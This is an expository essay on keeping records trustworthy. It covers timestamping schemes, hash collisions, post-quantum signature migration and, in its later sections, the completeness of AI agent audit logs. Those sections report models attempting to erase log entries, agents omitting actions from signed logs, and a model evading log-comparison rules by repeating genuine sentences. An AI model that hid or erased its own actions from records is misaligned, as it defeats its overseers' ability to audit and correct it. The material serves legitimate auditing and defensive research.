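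A timestamp shows that a file existed by a certain time, but the file may be much older. To show that it isn't, its author has to include something that nobody could have known earlier, such as a headline from that day's newspaper. A timestamp also doesn't rule out other versions. An agency could timestamp two tables on the same day, one with an unemployment rate of 4.1 percent and one with 4.2, and years later produce whichever suits it.

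### Linking each document to its neighbours

Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta, then at the research company Bellcore, wanted a timestamping service that could not backdate a document even if its operator was dishonest. One of the schemes in their paper *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (1991) works as follows:

1. A customer sends the service a document's hash, so the operator never sees the text.
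2. The service signs a certificate containing that hash, the time, a serial number, the customer's name and a hash that links it to the previous certificate.
3. When the next request arrives, the service tells the customer who made it.

Suppose the operator wants to insert a backdated ordinance between certificates 500 and 501. Certificate 501 already contains a hash that depends on certificate 500, and a customer has kept a signed copy of certificate 501 since 2019. A suspicious reader can ask that customer for the copy, then ask the next customer, and so on. Haber and Stornetta recognised that the operator could still invent a chain of customers longer than the reader is willing to check.

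The reader therefore has to trust the hash function and find at least one genuine customer nearby in the chain. The chain fixes the exact order of the documents, but the operator supplies the clock times. Customers who remember when they made their requests can contradict a time that is badly wrong.

Publishing a hash widely removes the need to track down other customers. Starting in 1995, Surety, a company Haber and Stornetta founded, published a weekly hash in the classified pages of *The New York Times*, computed from all the certificates it had issued that week. To backdate a document after the paper came out, someone would have to replace the copies in libraries across the country. The method dates a document only to the week, but it works even if Surety becomes dishonest or goes out of business. Readers do have to check the notice on paper or microfilm, because using an online newspaper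 archive means trusting that archive.

### Timestamp authorities and blockchains

Many commercial services instead follow RFC 3161, an internet standard by Adams, Cain and colleagues (2001). The requester sends a hash, usually with a random number. The service, called a timestamp authority, adds the time and a serial number, signs the result and sends it back. The random number proves the reply is new. The reply can also state the accuracy of the authority's clock, in units as small as a millionth of a second.

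This is far more precise than a weekly newspaper, but the reader has to trust the authority to be honest, keep an accurate clock and protect its key. No neighbouring certificate would contradict a backdated reply. A thief with the key could sign replies with any date, so Adams and colleagues warn that after a theft nobody can rely on any timestamp made with that key, including the genuine ones. They suggest keeping an audit trail of every reply, or getting timestamps from two authorities.

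A public blockchain can serve the same purpose as the newspaper. OpenTimestamps, a free service that the programmer Peter Todd announced in 2016, collects hashes from many users, combines them in a Merkle tree and puts the top hash in a Bitcoin transaction. Each user keeps the inclusion proof for their own hash. To remove the top hash later, an attacker would have to redo the computing work behind that block and every block since, fast enough to overtake the rest of the network. Bitcoin adds a block about every ten minutes, but its computers accept a block whose stated time is up to two hours ahead of their own clocks, so the timestamp reliably gives the day but may give the wrong hour.

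| Method | What the reader trusts | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Linked certificates | The hash function and a genuine customer nearby in the chain | Exact order; clock time from the operator |
| Hash in a newspaper | The hash function and surviving printed copies | The publication date, weekly in Surety's case |
| Timestamp authority | The authority's honesty, clock and key, and its signature algorithm | A second or better, if the clock is right |
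| Hash in Bitcoin | The hash function, and that no attacker controls most of the network's computing power | An hour or two |

For most laws and reports, a timestamp accurate to the week is precise enough. A statistic that moves financial markets may need one accurate to the second. Its publisher could get the time from a timestamping authority and print the hash in a newspaper as a check on the authority. If the authority backdated a timestamp by a month, the hash would be missing from the earlier month's newspapers.

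### If someone can forge signatures

All of these methods depend on cryptography that could weaken while the records still matter. Someone who found a way to produce valid signatures without the secret key could approve an amendment in the council's name, sign a tree head for an invented history in a log operator's name, or issue a timestamp dated 1999. Keeping the keys secure would not prevent this.

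Requiring signatures from several witnesses would help only a little. If the forger has to repeat the attack for each key, imitating five witnesses takes up to five times as much work as imitating one. But witnesses that use the same signature algorithm all become vulnerable at the same time, even if their operators are independent.

Old records are safer, because a library that saved a log's tree head in 2024 still has a hash that no altered history will match. A consistency proof depends on the hash function, not on the signature. The same is true of a hash printed in an old newspaper. Forged signatures could do Bitcoin great harm, since signatures control who can spend coins, but they would not change a hash already in an old block.

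When an operator signs two conflicting tree heads, the signatures are normally evidence against it. But if its signature algorithm is broken so that anyone can forge its signature, the operator can claim that someone else made one of the heads. Readers could no longer prove who was at fault, and a dishonest operator might therefore benefit from the break.

### If two documents can share a hash

If someone can find collisions in a hash function (pairs of different files with the same hash), then a logged hash, a signature or a hash printed in a newspaper may match two different documents.

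This has happened to SHA-1, a hash function with a 160-bit output. Finding a collision by trial and error should take around 2⁸⁰ attempts. *The first collision for full SHA-1* (Stevens, Bursztein and colleagues, 2017) presented two different PDF files with the same hash, found with about 2⁶³ computations, roughly 100,000 times fewer. *SHA-1 is a Shambles* (Leurent and Peyrin, 2020) showed how to produce a collision between files with different, freely chosen beginnings, at an estimated cost of about $45,000.

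Both attacks require the attacker to prepare the two files. Finding a second file that matches the hash of an existing document is much harder, and nobody has publicly done it for SHA-1. A SHA-1 hash printed in a newspaper in 2000 still identifies one document, as far as anyone knows, because nobody could make collisions then. A SHA-1 hash published today is weaker evidence, especially if the reader suspects the document's author. An outsider who wants to change a city's law has to match the hash of a text the city wrote, while a dishonest employee who drafts the text could prepare two versions with the same hash in advance.

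Git, which TAF uses to store the law, still relies on SHA-1 by default. TAF's developers began work in 2019, two years after the first public SHA-1 collision. The key-holders' signatures don't remove the weakness, because they sign Git's hash of each version of the law. If two texts had the same hash, the signatures would be valid for both.

Since 2017, Git has reduced the risk by rejecting files made with the known collision techniques, although a new technique might get past its check. The known techniques also leave stretches of meaningless data in the files, which would be easy to notice in the plain text of a law but much harder to notice in a PDF or picture stored beside it.

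Git has supported the stronger SHA-256 since version 2.29, but converting an existing collection would change the identifier of every past version, and the signed records refer to those identifiers. Vaderna and colleagues plan to convert once hosting services and other tools widely support the new format. Until then, they are watching for attacks that match an existing hash. This is the right warning sign for an outside attacker, but their threat model also includes a dishonest employee, for whom the collisions of 2017 and 2020 matter more.

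### The disclosures of December 2026

On December 2, 2026, the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the White House's cyber office announced in a joint statement that AI companies had found weaknesses affecting "some cryptography currently in use". They saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The same day, the NSA told operators and suppliers of the most sensitive US government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. These newer algorithms are designed to withstand a future quantum computer, which could break most of today's signatures.

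Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that each had found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They wrote that the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, have always existed, and do not affect the post-quantum standards of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The companies named no algorithm and are withholding their methods. Both plan to move their own systems to post-quantum algorithms in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they intended.

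Britain's National Cyber Security Centre supported the account. Its chief technical officer, Ollie Whitehouse, called the discovery new and valid but not an immediate threat (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*). The centre's support matters because the companies and the US agencies had consulted each other on what to disclose.

The timing caused some confusion because Anthropic had published research on lattices, the mathematics behind the main post-quantum standards, on November 30, and many people connected it with the government's warning. The two companies have since said that the findings are unrelated. In SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026), the computer scientist Steven Bellovin describes the lattice result as academically interesting but of little practical use to anyone without a quantum computer larger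 than the universe. NIST (2026) assessed the result and remains confident in its standards.

### Which archive signatures are exposed

The public cannot yet tell which archive signatures, if any, are exposed, though several experts have tried to work it out from the NSA's wording. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, concludes that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. Many modern signatures use elliptic curves, and the most common 256-bit curves are P-256 and the one used by the signature algorithm Ed25519. The NSA told operators to look for algorithms outside its approved lists. Its examples included Ed25519's family and, by implication, P-256, but not the older algorithm RSA or the larger curve P-384.

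Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure. The NSA's guidance from May 2025 already specified P-384 and large RSA keys, so the agency could have written the same list without any new attack. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, add that none of the listed algorithms had been approved for national security systems, and that the guidance does not describe them as broken.

Other clues come from people who may know more. Soghoian (*Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, 2026) reports that the security writer Bruce Schneier heard from a source he considers reliable that P-256 was broken. Cryptographers may call an algorithm broken when an attack is faster than it should be, even if the attack is still impractical. Matthew Prince, whose company Cloudflare received a briefing, advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. Bellovin concluded the opposite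 about RSA because the NSA still accepts it. The clues point more towards the 256-bit curves than anywhere else, but the evidence is thin because it rests on an unnamed source and a disputed reading of a list.

If Valsorda is right, many logs have a problem, because the original standard for certificate logs lets operators sign only with P-256 or RSA, and witnesses commonly sign with Ed25519. The NSA's examples include no hash function, which is mildly reassuring, but the passage was about signatures, certificates and key exchange, so it would not necessarily have mentioned one.

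TAF's assumptions now look less safe than they did when Vaderna and colleagues presented the system in February 2026. The researchers assumed that RSA-4096, Ed25519 and SHA-256 would stay secure for at least ten years, and their threat model excludes a break of RSA-4096 or Ed25519 before 2035. This was conventional, since NIST's advice was to move to post-quantum algorithms by 2035. Ten months later, a well-informed cryptographer thought Ed25519 was probably broken or badly weakened. He may be wrong, but a city that relies on Ed25519 can no longer assume it will stay secure until 2035.

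NIST is reconsidering that timetable and, according to Soghoian, will soon publish a faster schedule for retiring the older algorithms. NIST did not identify any of them as weakened in its statement, so archivists still have little basis for deciding which signatures to replace first.

### Renewing evidence before it fails

Old evidence can outlive its algorithms if someone renews it in time. The method goes back to Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1993), and *Evidence Record Syntax*, an internet standard by Gondrom, Brandner and Pordesch (2007), also called RFC 4998, sets out a format for it. Before the old algorithm fails, the archive gets a new timestamp, made with a stronger algorithm, that covers the old one. Suppose a city does this for an ordinance:

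- **March 1, 2020:** The city gets a timestamp for the ordinance, signed with an elliptic-curve algorithm.
- **June 1, 2027:** It gets a second timestamp, signed with a post-quantum algorithm, that covers the first.
- **2031:** Someone publishes a practical way to forge the elliptic-curve signature.
- **2040:** A court asks whether the ordinance existed in 2020.

The court starts with the newer timestamp. Its signature is still sound, so the 2020 timestamp must have existed by June 2027. Nobody could forge the older signature at that time, so the 2020 timestamp must be genuine, and the ordinance existed in March 2020. If the post-quantum algorithm starts to look weak in 2045, the city can add a third timestamp in the same way.

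Now suppose a neighbouring city waits until 2032 to renew its 2020 timestamp. The new timestamp proves that the old one existed by 2032, but by then anyone could have forged a timestamp dated 2020. A forgery would look the same as the genuine timestamp and could also get a valid new one. Renewal preserves only what the evidence still proves at that point, so it cannot restore the city's lost proof of the 2020 date.

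Gondrom and colleagues distinguish two kinds of renewal. If only the signature is ageing, the archive hashes the old timestamp and gets a new one for it, without opening the documents. This takes very little work because one new timestamp can cover a whole tree of old ones. If the hash function is weakening, the archive has to read every document again, hash it with a stronger function, and timestamp the new hashes together with the old evidence. Reading Harvard's copy of federal data from disk would take about a day.

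Renewing the hashes would also work for TAF's old versions. A city could record a SHA-256 hash of each version's full contents and timestamp the list, without changing Git's identifiers. Each month of delay adds more versions with only a SHA-1 hash. But an archive that has lawfully erased a document can't hash it again, so its entry will always depend on the old hash function.

The hardest part of renewal is knowing the deadline. The timeline above gives a year for the break, but people who find a break may keep it secret. Anthropic and OpenAI are not publishing exactly when they made their discoveries, and Soghoian says only people with access to classified information can say whether the NSA already knew of the weaknesses. A lawyer in 2040 could therefore argue that a renewal in June 2027 came too late. The city's best answer would be evidence that doesn't depend on a signature, such as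 a hash printed in a 2020 newspaper or a library's copy of the ordinance from that year.

An archive could start collecting such evidence now. It could hash all its documents, signatures and timestamps, combine the hashes in a Merkle tree, print the top hash in a newspaper and send it to several libraries. This needs no post-quantum software. It would show that every signature in the collection existed by December 2026, but not whether any had been forged before then.

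### Moving logs to post-quantum signatures

A transparency log is fairly easy to move to new signatures because the operator signs only its tree heads. Known quantum attacks weaken a hash function such as SHA-256 far less than they weaken today's signatures, so the tree doesn't need to be rebuilt. The operator adds a post-quantum key and uses it to sign the next head, which covers every earlier entry. Consistency proofs from older heads still work.

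The main obstacle to post-quantum website certificates is the size of the signatures. A P-256 signature is 64 bytes, while one from the smallest version of ML-DSA, NIST's main post-quantum signature standard, is 2,420. A browser receives several signatures each time it connects to a website, including those in the log receipts. The batch certificates that Google is testing require much less data because each website sends an inclusion proof instead of several signatures. For a batch of a million certificates, the proof needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

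Signature size matters much less for public records. Five witness signatures made with ML-DSA would add about 12 kilobytes to a document that people may download once and keep for decades. An archive could even use SLH-DSA, another NIST standard, which has larger signatures. Its security depends only on hash functions, which the archive's log already relies on. According to Matishak and Martin, Anthropic thinks its lattice research lowers long-term confidence in the kind of lattice ML-DSA is built on. An archive planning for a century therefore has a reason not to depend on ML-DSA alone.

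Valsorda reports that ML-DSA, a post-quantum signature scheme, is nowhere near as widely available for certificates as post-quantum encryption is for protecting traffic. Until an organisation can use ML-DSA, he recommends P-384 or RSA with 3,072-bit keys. Vaderna and colleagues describe TAF as one of the first systems in real use to adopt post-quantum signatures, although their threat model still relies on RSA-4096 and Ed25519.

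Custodians of published laws and statistics have good reason to update their digital signatures before their encryption, because these records are not secret. Most advice puts encryption first, because adversaries are already recording secret traffic to decrypt later. Matishak and Martin report that a June 2026 executive order accordingly gives US agencies until 2030 to change how their most important systems exchange encryption keys, and until 2031 to change digital signatures. Custodians may also need new equipment. The NSA warns that algorithms built into hardware can be difficult or impossible to update, so a city that keeps its signing keys on small hardware devices should find out whether those devices can run the new signature algorithms.

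Hurst points out that if an attacker can forge certificates under an old root (the key from which other keys get their authority), every program that still trusts that root is exposed, even if it also trusts the replacement. A browser can eventually drop the old key, but an archive still needs it to check the records it signed in 2020. The archive's software would therefore have to reject any signature made with that key unless a sound timestamp showed that the signature existed before the algorithm failed.

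## Events that were never recorded

Signatures, timestamps and consistency proofs protect a record once it exists, but they do nothing for an event that nobody recorded. The Veterans Affairs dataset with the relabelled column had an empty change log, and as far as anyone knows, nobody had tampered with it. If the agency had signed the log, timestamped it and shown it to seven witnesses, every integrity check would have passed, even though the log was missing the relabelling.

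### An overloaded audit log

Entries also go missing by accident. The certificate authority Certainly lost part of its audit trail during a planned load test on April 1 and 2, 2026. Its machines were issuing 280 to 360 certificates a second when the channel that carries messages to the system log filled up, according to its preliminary incident report, *Missing audit log entries for certificates issued during capacity testing* (2026). Some or all of the expected audit entries were missing for 5,868 certificates, about 20 seconds' output at that speed.

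The harm was small, because the test had generated all but one of these certificates and all of them had expired by the time Certainly reported the gap. But the software kept issuing certificates while it was losing the entries, and Certainly noticed only during its annual audit. A hash chain computed by the log server would not have revealed the loss, because the chain would have linked only the entries that arrived, and it would have passed every check.

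Google Trust Services (2025), Google's certificate authority, reported a much smaller gap. One authorisation event for one certificate never reached its audit log because of a race condition, a fault that depends on the order in which processes run. A self-auditing tool detected the missing entry. Such checks are possible because every certificate is evidence that certain log entries should exist.

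Researchers have paid more attention to altered entries than to lost ones. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026), which describes a design for AI agents with powerful permissions, notes the literature's focus on making logs immutable and instead examines whether a log stays complete under real load.

### When the agent's own software keeps the log

An AI agent's log usually comes from its harness, the program that passes messages to and from the language model, runs the tools the model calls and records what happened. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, examined sixteen agent frameworks and found that only the harness wrote the log in each one. Thirteen kept nothing that an outsider could check without trusting the software. The other three kept an append-only log, but the same software wrote it. A language model made these judgements, giving the file and line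 for each. A model from another company agreed on fifteen of the sixteen, but no human repeated this part of the audit.

SWE-agent, a widely used harness, leaves gaps in its logs even when nobody interferes. It accepts only one tool request per reply. If the model sends more, the harness rejects the reply and asks for a single request, but saves neither the reply nor the rejection. It rejected replies, for this reason or one other, in 19 of 28 runs with one company's model. Everything in the resulting logs is true, but nothing in them suggests that part of the conversation is missing. Dai and colleagues found 33 misleading logs among 365 that nobody had altered, and nearly all of the misleading ones came from SWE-agent.

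In tests, OpenAI's models sometimes tried to erase log entries. An agent that can keep an entry out of the log doesn't need to erase it, and none of the safeguards for existing entries would catch the omission.

### Three verdicts on a claim

Companies make sweeping claims about their AI agents, such as that every action is logged or that a person approves every email. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao and colleagues (2026) call a claim auditable if it specifies four things in advance: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records that would settle the matter and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. "Our agent is safe" is not auditable because it specifies none of these.

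An auditor can reach one of three verdicts on a claim that every action met a policy. The claim is *contradicted* if the records establish that at least one action broke the policy. It is *supported* if there is evidence that the records cover every relevant action and that each action met the policy. Otherwise it is *undecidable*, and the auditor names the missing record.

Zhao and colleagues illustrate this with an invented firm whose agent summarises documents and emails them. The firm says that a person approves every external email. Zhao and colleagues make this claim checkable by narrowing it to emails with attachments that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026. Under the firm's policy, each of these emails needs a grant, a permission from the firm's authorisation server that names the recipient and the attachment's hash. A signed-in person must approve the grant before the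 email goes out.

The auditor has three logs, each written by a different system. The agent writes its own log, which is signed and hash-chained. The authorisation server logs the grants. The mail gateway, which every external email must pass through, logs deliveries and calculates the hash of each attachment.

| Email | What the logs contain | Verdict on the email |
|---|---|---|
| tx-19 | The agent's log names a grant. The server logged a user's approval of it at 10:02:11, and the gateway logged a delivery at 10:02:15 with the same recipient and attachment. | Met the policy |
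| tx-23 | The gateway logged the delivery. The agent's log has a confirmation from its chat window but no grant, and the server has no matching grant. | Broke the policy |
| tx-31 | The agent's log names no grant, and the firm lost the server's log for that hour. | Undecidable |
| A fourth email | The gateway logged a delivery from the agent's account. The agent's log has no entry, and the server has no matching grant. | Undecidable |

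Email tx-23 contradicts the firm's claim if the server's log is complete for the period when someone could have issued a grant. The confirmation in the chat window does not support the claim, because the agent's own interface recorded it and the policy requires a grant from the server. The verdict does not settle whether the user meant to send the email or who is legally responsible.

Reporting tx-31 as a violation would be wrong, because the lost hour may have contained a valid grant. The fourth email is harder to assess, because the agent's log passes every signature and hash check but has only three entries where the gateway has four. The agent may have sent the email outside its usual path, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. If the gateway recorded which program sent each message, the auditor could tell whether the agent was responsible.

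Without tx-23, the auditor could not decide whether the claim about March was true until they had matched every delivery in the gateway's log to a grant. One bad email is enough to contradict the claim, so supporting it requires evidence about every email.

### Why signing the log does not help

An auditor who reads only an agent's log cannot tell whether the agent sent an email it did not record. In one possible history, the agent sends two emails in March, both with valid grants, and logs both. In a second, it also sends a third email that nobody approved and leaves it out of the log. The log is identical in both histories, so the auditor must give the same verdict in both on the claim that every email was approved. "Supported" would be wrong in the second history and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first, so the only safe verdict is "undecidable".

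Even if the agent signs its entries, chains them with hashes and regularly sends the latest hash to an outside witness, the auditor still can't tell the two histories apart. The third email never enters the log, so all of these steps happen the same way in both.

This proof needs few premises. The audited party must be able to leave an action out of its log, and an action must be able to break the policy without changing any outside record the auditor reads. The verdict rule must also be *sound*, meaning it never supports a false claim or contradicts a true one.

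The mail gateway removes one of those premises. If every external email passes through it, the third email changes its log and the two histories look different. Zhao and colleagues prove that support is impossible without evidence of this kind, but not that a gateway is enough, because an agent might find a way around it.

The verdicts on individual emails depend on further assumptions. The authorisation server and gateway must accurately record what passes through them. The audited party must be unable to alter or forge those records, and must never log an action that did not happen. An approval from a signed-in account must come from the account's holder. These are strong assumptions to make about a capable agent. If it had an employee's login, it could approve its own grant, and the resulting email would look as well documented as tx-19.

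Soundness is arguably too strict a standard. Auditors routinely accept evidence short of certainty, and Zhao and colleagues leave out sampling and the question of which errors are large enough to matter. Their rule returns "undecidable" for both a firm with a long record of honest logging and an evasive one, which a practical auditor would want to distinguish. But a looser standard would not make a signed log adequate evidence that nothing is missing, because a signature on the existing entries makes it no less likely that the agent left one out at the time.

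Accountants have long dealt with the same problem. To check that a company's books are complete, they start from outside evidence, such as confirmations from third parties, and trace it into the books. By default, there is no outside record to check an agent's log against, so someone has to arrange for another party to keep one.

### Testing a log outside the agent's control

Dai and colleagues built and tested such a counterpart. They gave aider, a programming agent, a hash chain over its own log, then made its harness falsify the log as it ran. In 14 runs the harness left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain passed its check in all 28 runs.

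A separate ledger, which the harness could not write to, recorded the same runs at two points. A relay program logged every message between the harness and the model, and the agent's closed environment logged every process that started and every file that changed. A script compared the ledger with the harness's log. Anything only in the ledger was an omission, and anything only in the harness's log was a fabrication or a rewrite. It detected all 28 falsehoods.

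Both results were expected. The harness computed its hashes over the false entries, so the chain could not catch them, and the researchers knew in advance what the outside ledger should find. Their later tests are better evidence. In one, the researchers fixed all the comparison rules before the logs existed. The rules caught 64 of 66 alterations, and the check for added or rewritten text raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs. In an earlier test, the comparison caught 109 of 115 alterations, but 37 of the 115 unaltered logs also raised alarms under the exemptions named beforehand. Further exemptions reduced that to one, though the researchers wrote some of them after reading the logs.

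They also gave a language model the rules and asked it to slip false entries past them. All 65 attempts with newly written text failed, but all 35 that repeated a genuine sentence from the same log got through, because the rules checked only whether the ledger contained the sentence. A one-line change that let each genuine sentence count only once stopped all 50 attempts in the next round, but it also caused false alarms on 2 of 21 unaltered logs from one agent.

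Careful reading was a poor substitute for the outside ledger. One AI model noticed 85 percent of the alterations but also flagged 42 percent of the clean logs. The model that best distinguished altered logs from clean ones noticed 49 percent of the alterations and flagged 5 percent of the clean logs. Panels of three people noticed 37 percent of the alterations. Omissions were especially hard to detect. One AI model judged 7 of the 14 logs with a missing reply to be unfaithful, but it also rejected 5 of 13 faithful logs. Another caught 8 of the 14 but rejected 11 of 14 faithful logs.

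Where the second record is kept also matters. In another experiment, a program changed a failed software test result to a pass before either the model or the harness's log received it. The ledger of messages then recorded the same false pass. The record of processes included the failed test's exit code, which exposed the change in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide.

An outside ledger still depends on whoever runs it. Dai and colleagues assumed an honest operator, but found that the model provider's own copies of calls could serve as a partial check. All 708 of the provider's stored calls matched the ledger exactly. The study covered only five harnesses and tasks of at most seven minutes, so it shows little about how well the method would work for an agent that spends days on an agency's databases.

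### What published designs for agents leave out

The *Agent Flight Recorder* design explicitly lists completeness as a non-goal. It records each action at the gateway through which an agent calls its tools, from the request through any human approval to the effect, so it misses any action that bypasses the gateway. It also groups events in batches. Removing a whole batch breaks the link to the next one, but leaving out a single event within a batch leaves no trace.

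Running the gateway in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that can prove which program it is running, could strengthen the design. An auditor could then check that the gateway was running an unmodified, published program instead of trusting the operator. *Agent Flight Recorder* leaves this to future work and warns that it would not guarantee that every event is recorded, since someone might steal the key behind the proof or act through a channel outside the protected area.

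It also excludes the model's reasoning, partly to protect privacy and partly because model providers may forbid customers to log it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) instead recommends that developers log reasoning, including rejected plans. But the reasoning would come from the party under investigation, so it could not prove that the log was complete.

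*Autonomous Action Runtime Management(AARM)* (2026), a specification for controlling agents, requires a signed receipt for refused and postponed actions as well as permitted ones. This is useful because a series of refusals may be the only sign that an agent tried something it should not have. However, the specification accepts Ed25519 or P-256 signatures, and the December disclosures have put both in doubt.

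*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) makes a stronger claim, describing the architecture's records as "complete by construction". The architecture records every decision it makes about an agent's actions, so the claim is reasonable for those decisions. The claim cannot cover actions about which the architecture never made a decision.

*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) describes Sello, a protocol in which the service an agent contacts, not the agent itself, records the transaction. The service writes and signs a receipt, encrypts it so that only the agent's owner can read it, and sends it to a public transparency log. The agent and its operator never hold the signing key, so they cannot forge a receipt or alter one after the service has published it.

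Figuera compares Sello with seven other receipt systems and concludes that the receiving service does not sign the receipts in any of them. In most, the signer is the agent, its platform or a relay that the operator controls. The comparison is a little unfair to Signet, because the paper itself describes Signet's receiving server as signing with its own key.

Sello also has large gaps, which Figuera acknowledges. An agent that contacts no participating service generates no receipts, so its owner cannot tell whether it was idle or busy elsewhere. A service could collude with the operator. The log could return ten receipts when it holds twenty, and all ten would pass every check. To rule that out, the owner would have to download the whole log, use several independent logs, or get the operator to sign a statement that the list is complete. Receipts depend on an authorisation token that the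 agent presents, so an agent that broke into a government portal, as in Australia, would probably leave none. No services had adopted Sello when Figuera wrote in May 2026.

### What the EU will require

The European Union's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime, according to the European Commission's *Article 12* page. The logs must cover events that help to identify risks and substantial modifications, and to monitor the system in use. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces against a database, the logs must record at least the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result.

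These rules were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but an amending law that entered into force on July 27 postponed them, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). They will now apply from December 2, 2027, to systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, and from August 2, 2028, to AI in products that the Act classes as high-risk, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*. Whether the rules cover an agent depends on its use, and they may well not cover one that reformats tables for a statistical agency.

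Article 12 largely lets the company choose what data to log. aai-institute's *record keeping*, a guide for engineers, advises basing that choice on the system's purpose and a risk assessment. Article 12 does not mention hashes or signatures, and it does not require anyone other than the system to keep a record. A company could therefore comply with the wording by keeping a log that its own agent writes, and nobody outside the company could verify that the log was complete.

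Technical standards may fill some of the gaps. According to VDE, a German engineering association, the draft European standard EN 18229-1 covers how to implement logging and choose the relevant events. The draft refers to an international standard on AI logging, ISO/IEC 24970. Neither standard was final when Zhao and colleagues wrote in autumn 2026. AIMS, a separate internet draft on agents' identities, requires tamper-evident audit records. But its minimum fields omit details that determine an action's effect, such as an email's recipient, so a log could satisfy the draft and still be useless for checking the approvals in the email example.

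Zhao and colleagues propose that standards require each organisation to name an independent second writer for every type of consequential action and to compare the two records routinely. This would improve completeness more than requiring stronger signatures would.

### The price of a second record

Keeping a second record creates another collection of sensitive data. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that a complete log may contain an agent's full task, its reasoning and personal information, which makes it a valuable target. Zhao and colleagues recommend keeping only the fields the verdict requires. The mail gateway in their example needs the recipient and the attachment's hash, but not the attachment itself. Sello similarly stores only hashes of what the agent sent and received. Its public log still reveals which service signed each receipt, and an owner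 who loses the decryption key can never read the old receipts.

Computing costs are modest by comparison. Figuera measured about 0.45 milliseconds of computing per 467-byte receipt, excluding the time to send it to a public log. *Agent Flight Recorder* uses 512 bytes per event. Publishing its hashes after every 100 events would cost an estimated $2.30 per 100,000 events on a cheaper network built on the Ethereum blockchain, or $6,885 on Ethereum itself. Dai and colleagues' ledger took up 2.78 times as much space as the logs it checked, though they calculate that 1.08 times would have been enough. These figures exclude the salaries of the people who would run the second system and investigate mismatches, which would probably be the larger expense.

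The hardest requirement to meet is that every action must pass through one point. Dai and colleagues enforced this by blocking all of the agent's network access except through the logging relay, and no outside connection bypassed the relay in 84 runs. This is manageable for a programming agent with a short task, but a public agency has old databases, administrators with direct access and staff who share accounts, any of which may provide another route. If the agent being logged also has administrator access to the relay, the second record is no longer independent.

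An agency would also have to decide what happens when the recorder fails. It could let work continue and accept a gap in the record, as Certainly's software did, or it could delay each action until the entry is stored, as the newer certificate logs do before they issue a receipt. A delay makes sense for changes to a land register, where waiting an hour does little harm, but it is harder to justify for a flood warning.

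An agency that lets an AI agent update its statistics could require every change to go through a publishing server run by a different department. The server would log the hash of each new version, and an auditor would compare the server's log with the agent's log and the approvals. This would catch an update that the agent published but did not log. It would miss a file that somebody changed directly in storage, unless someone outside the agency also downloaded and hashed the published tables. It would also miss a survey response that the agent discarded before calculating the table. To find that, the auditor would need the interviewers' own count of completed interviews.
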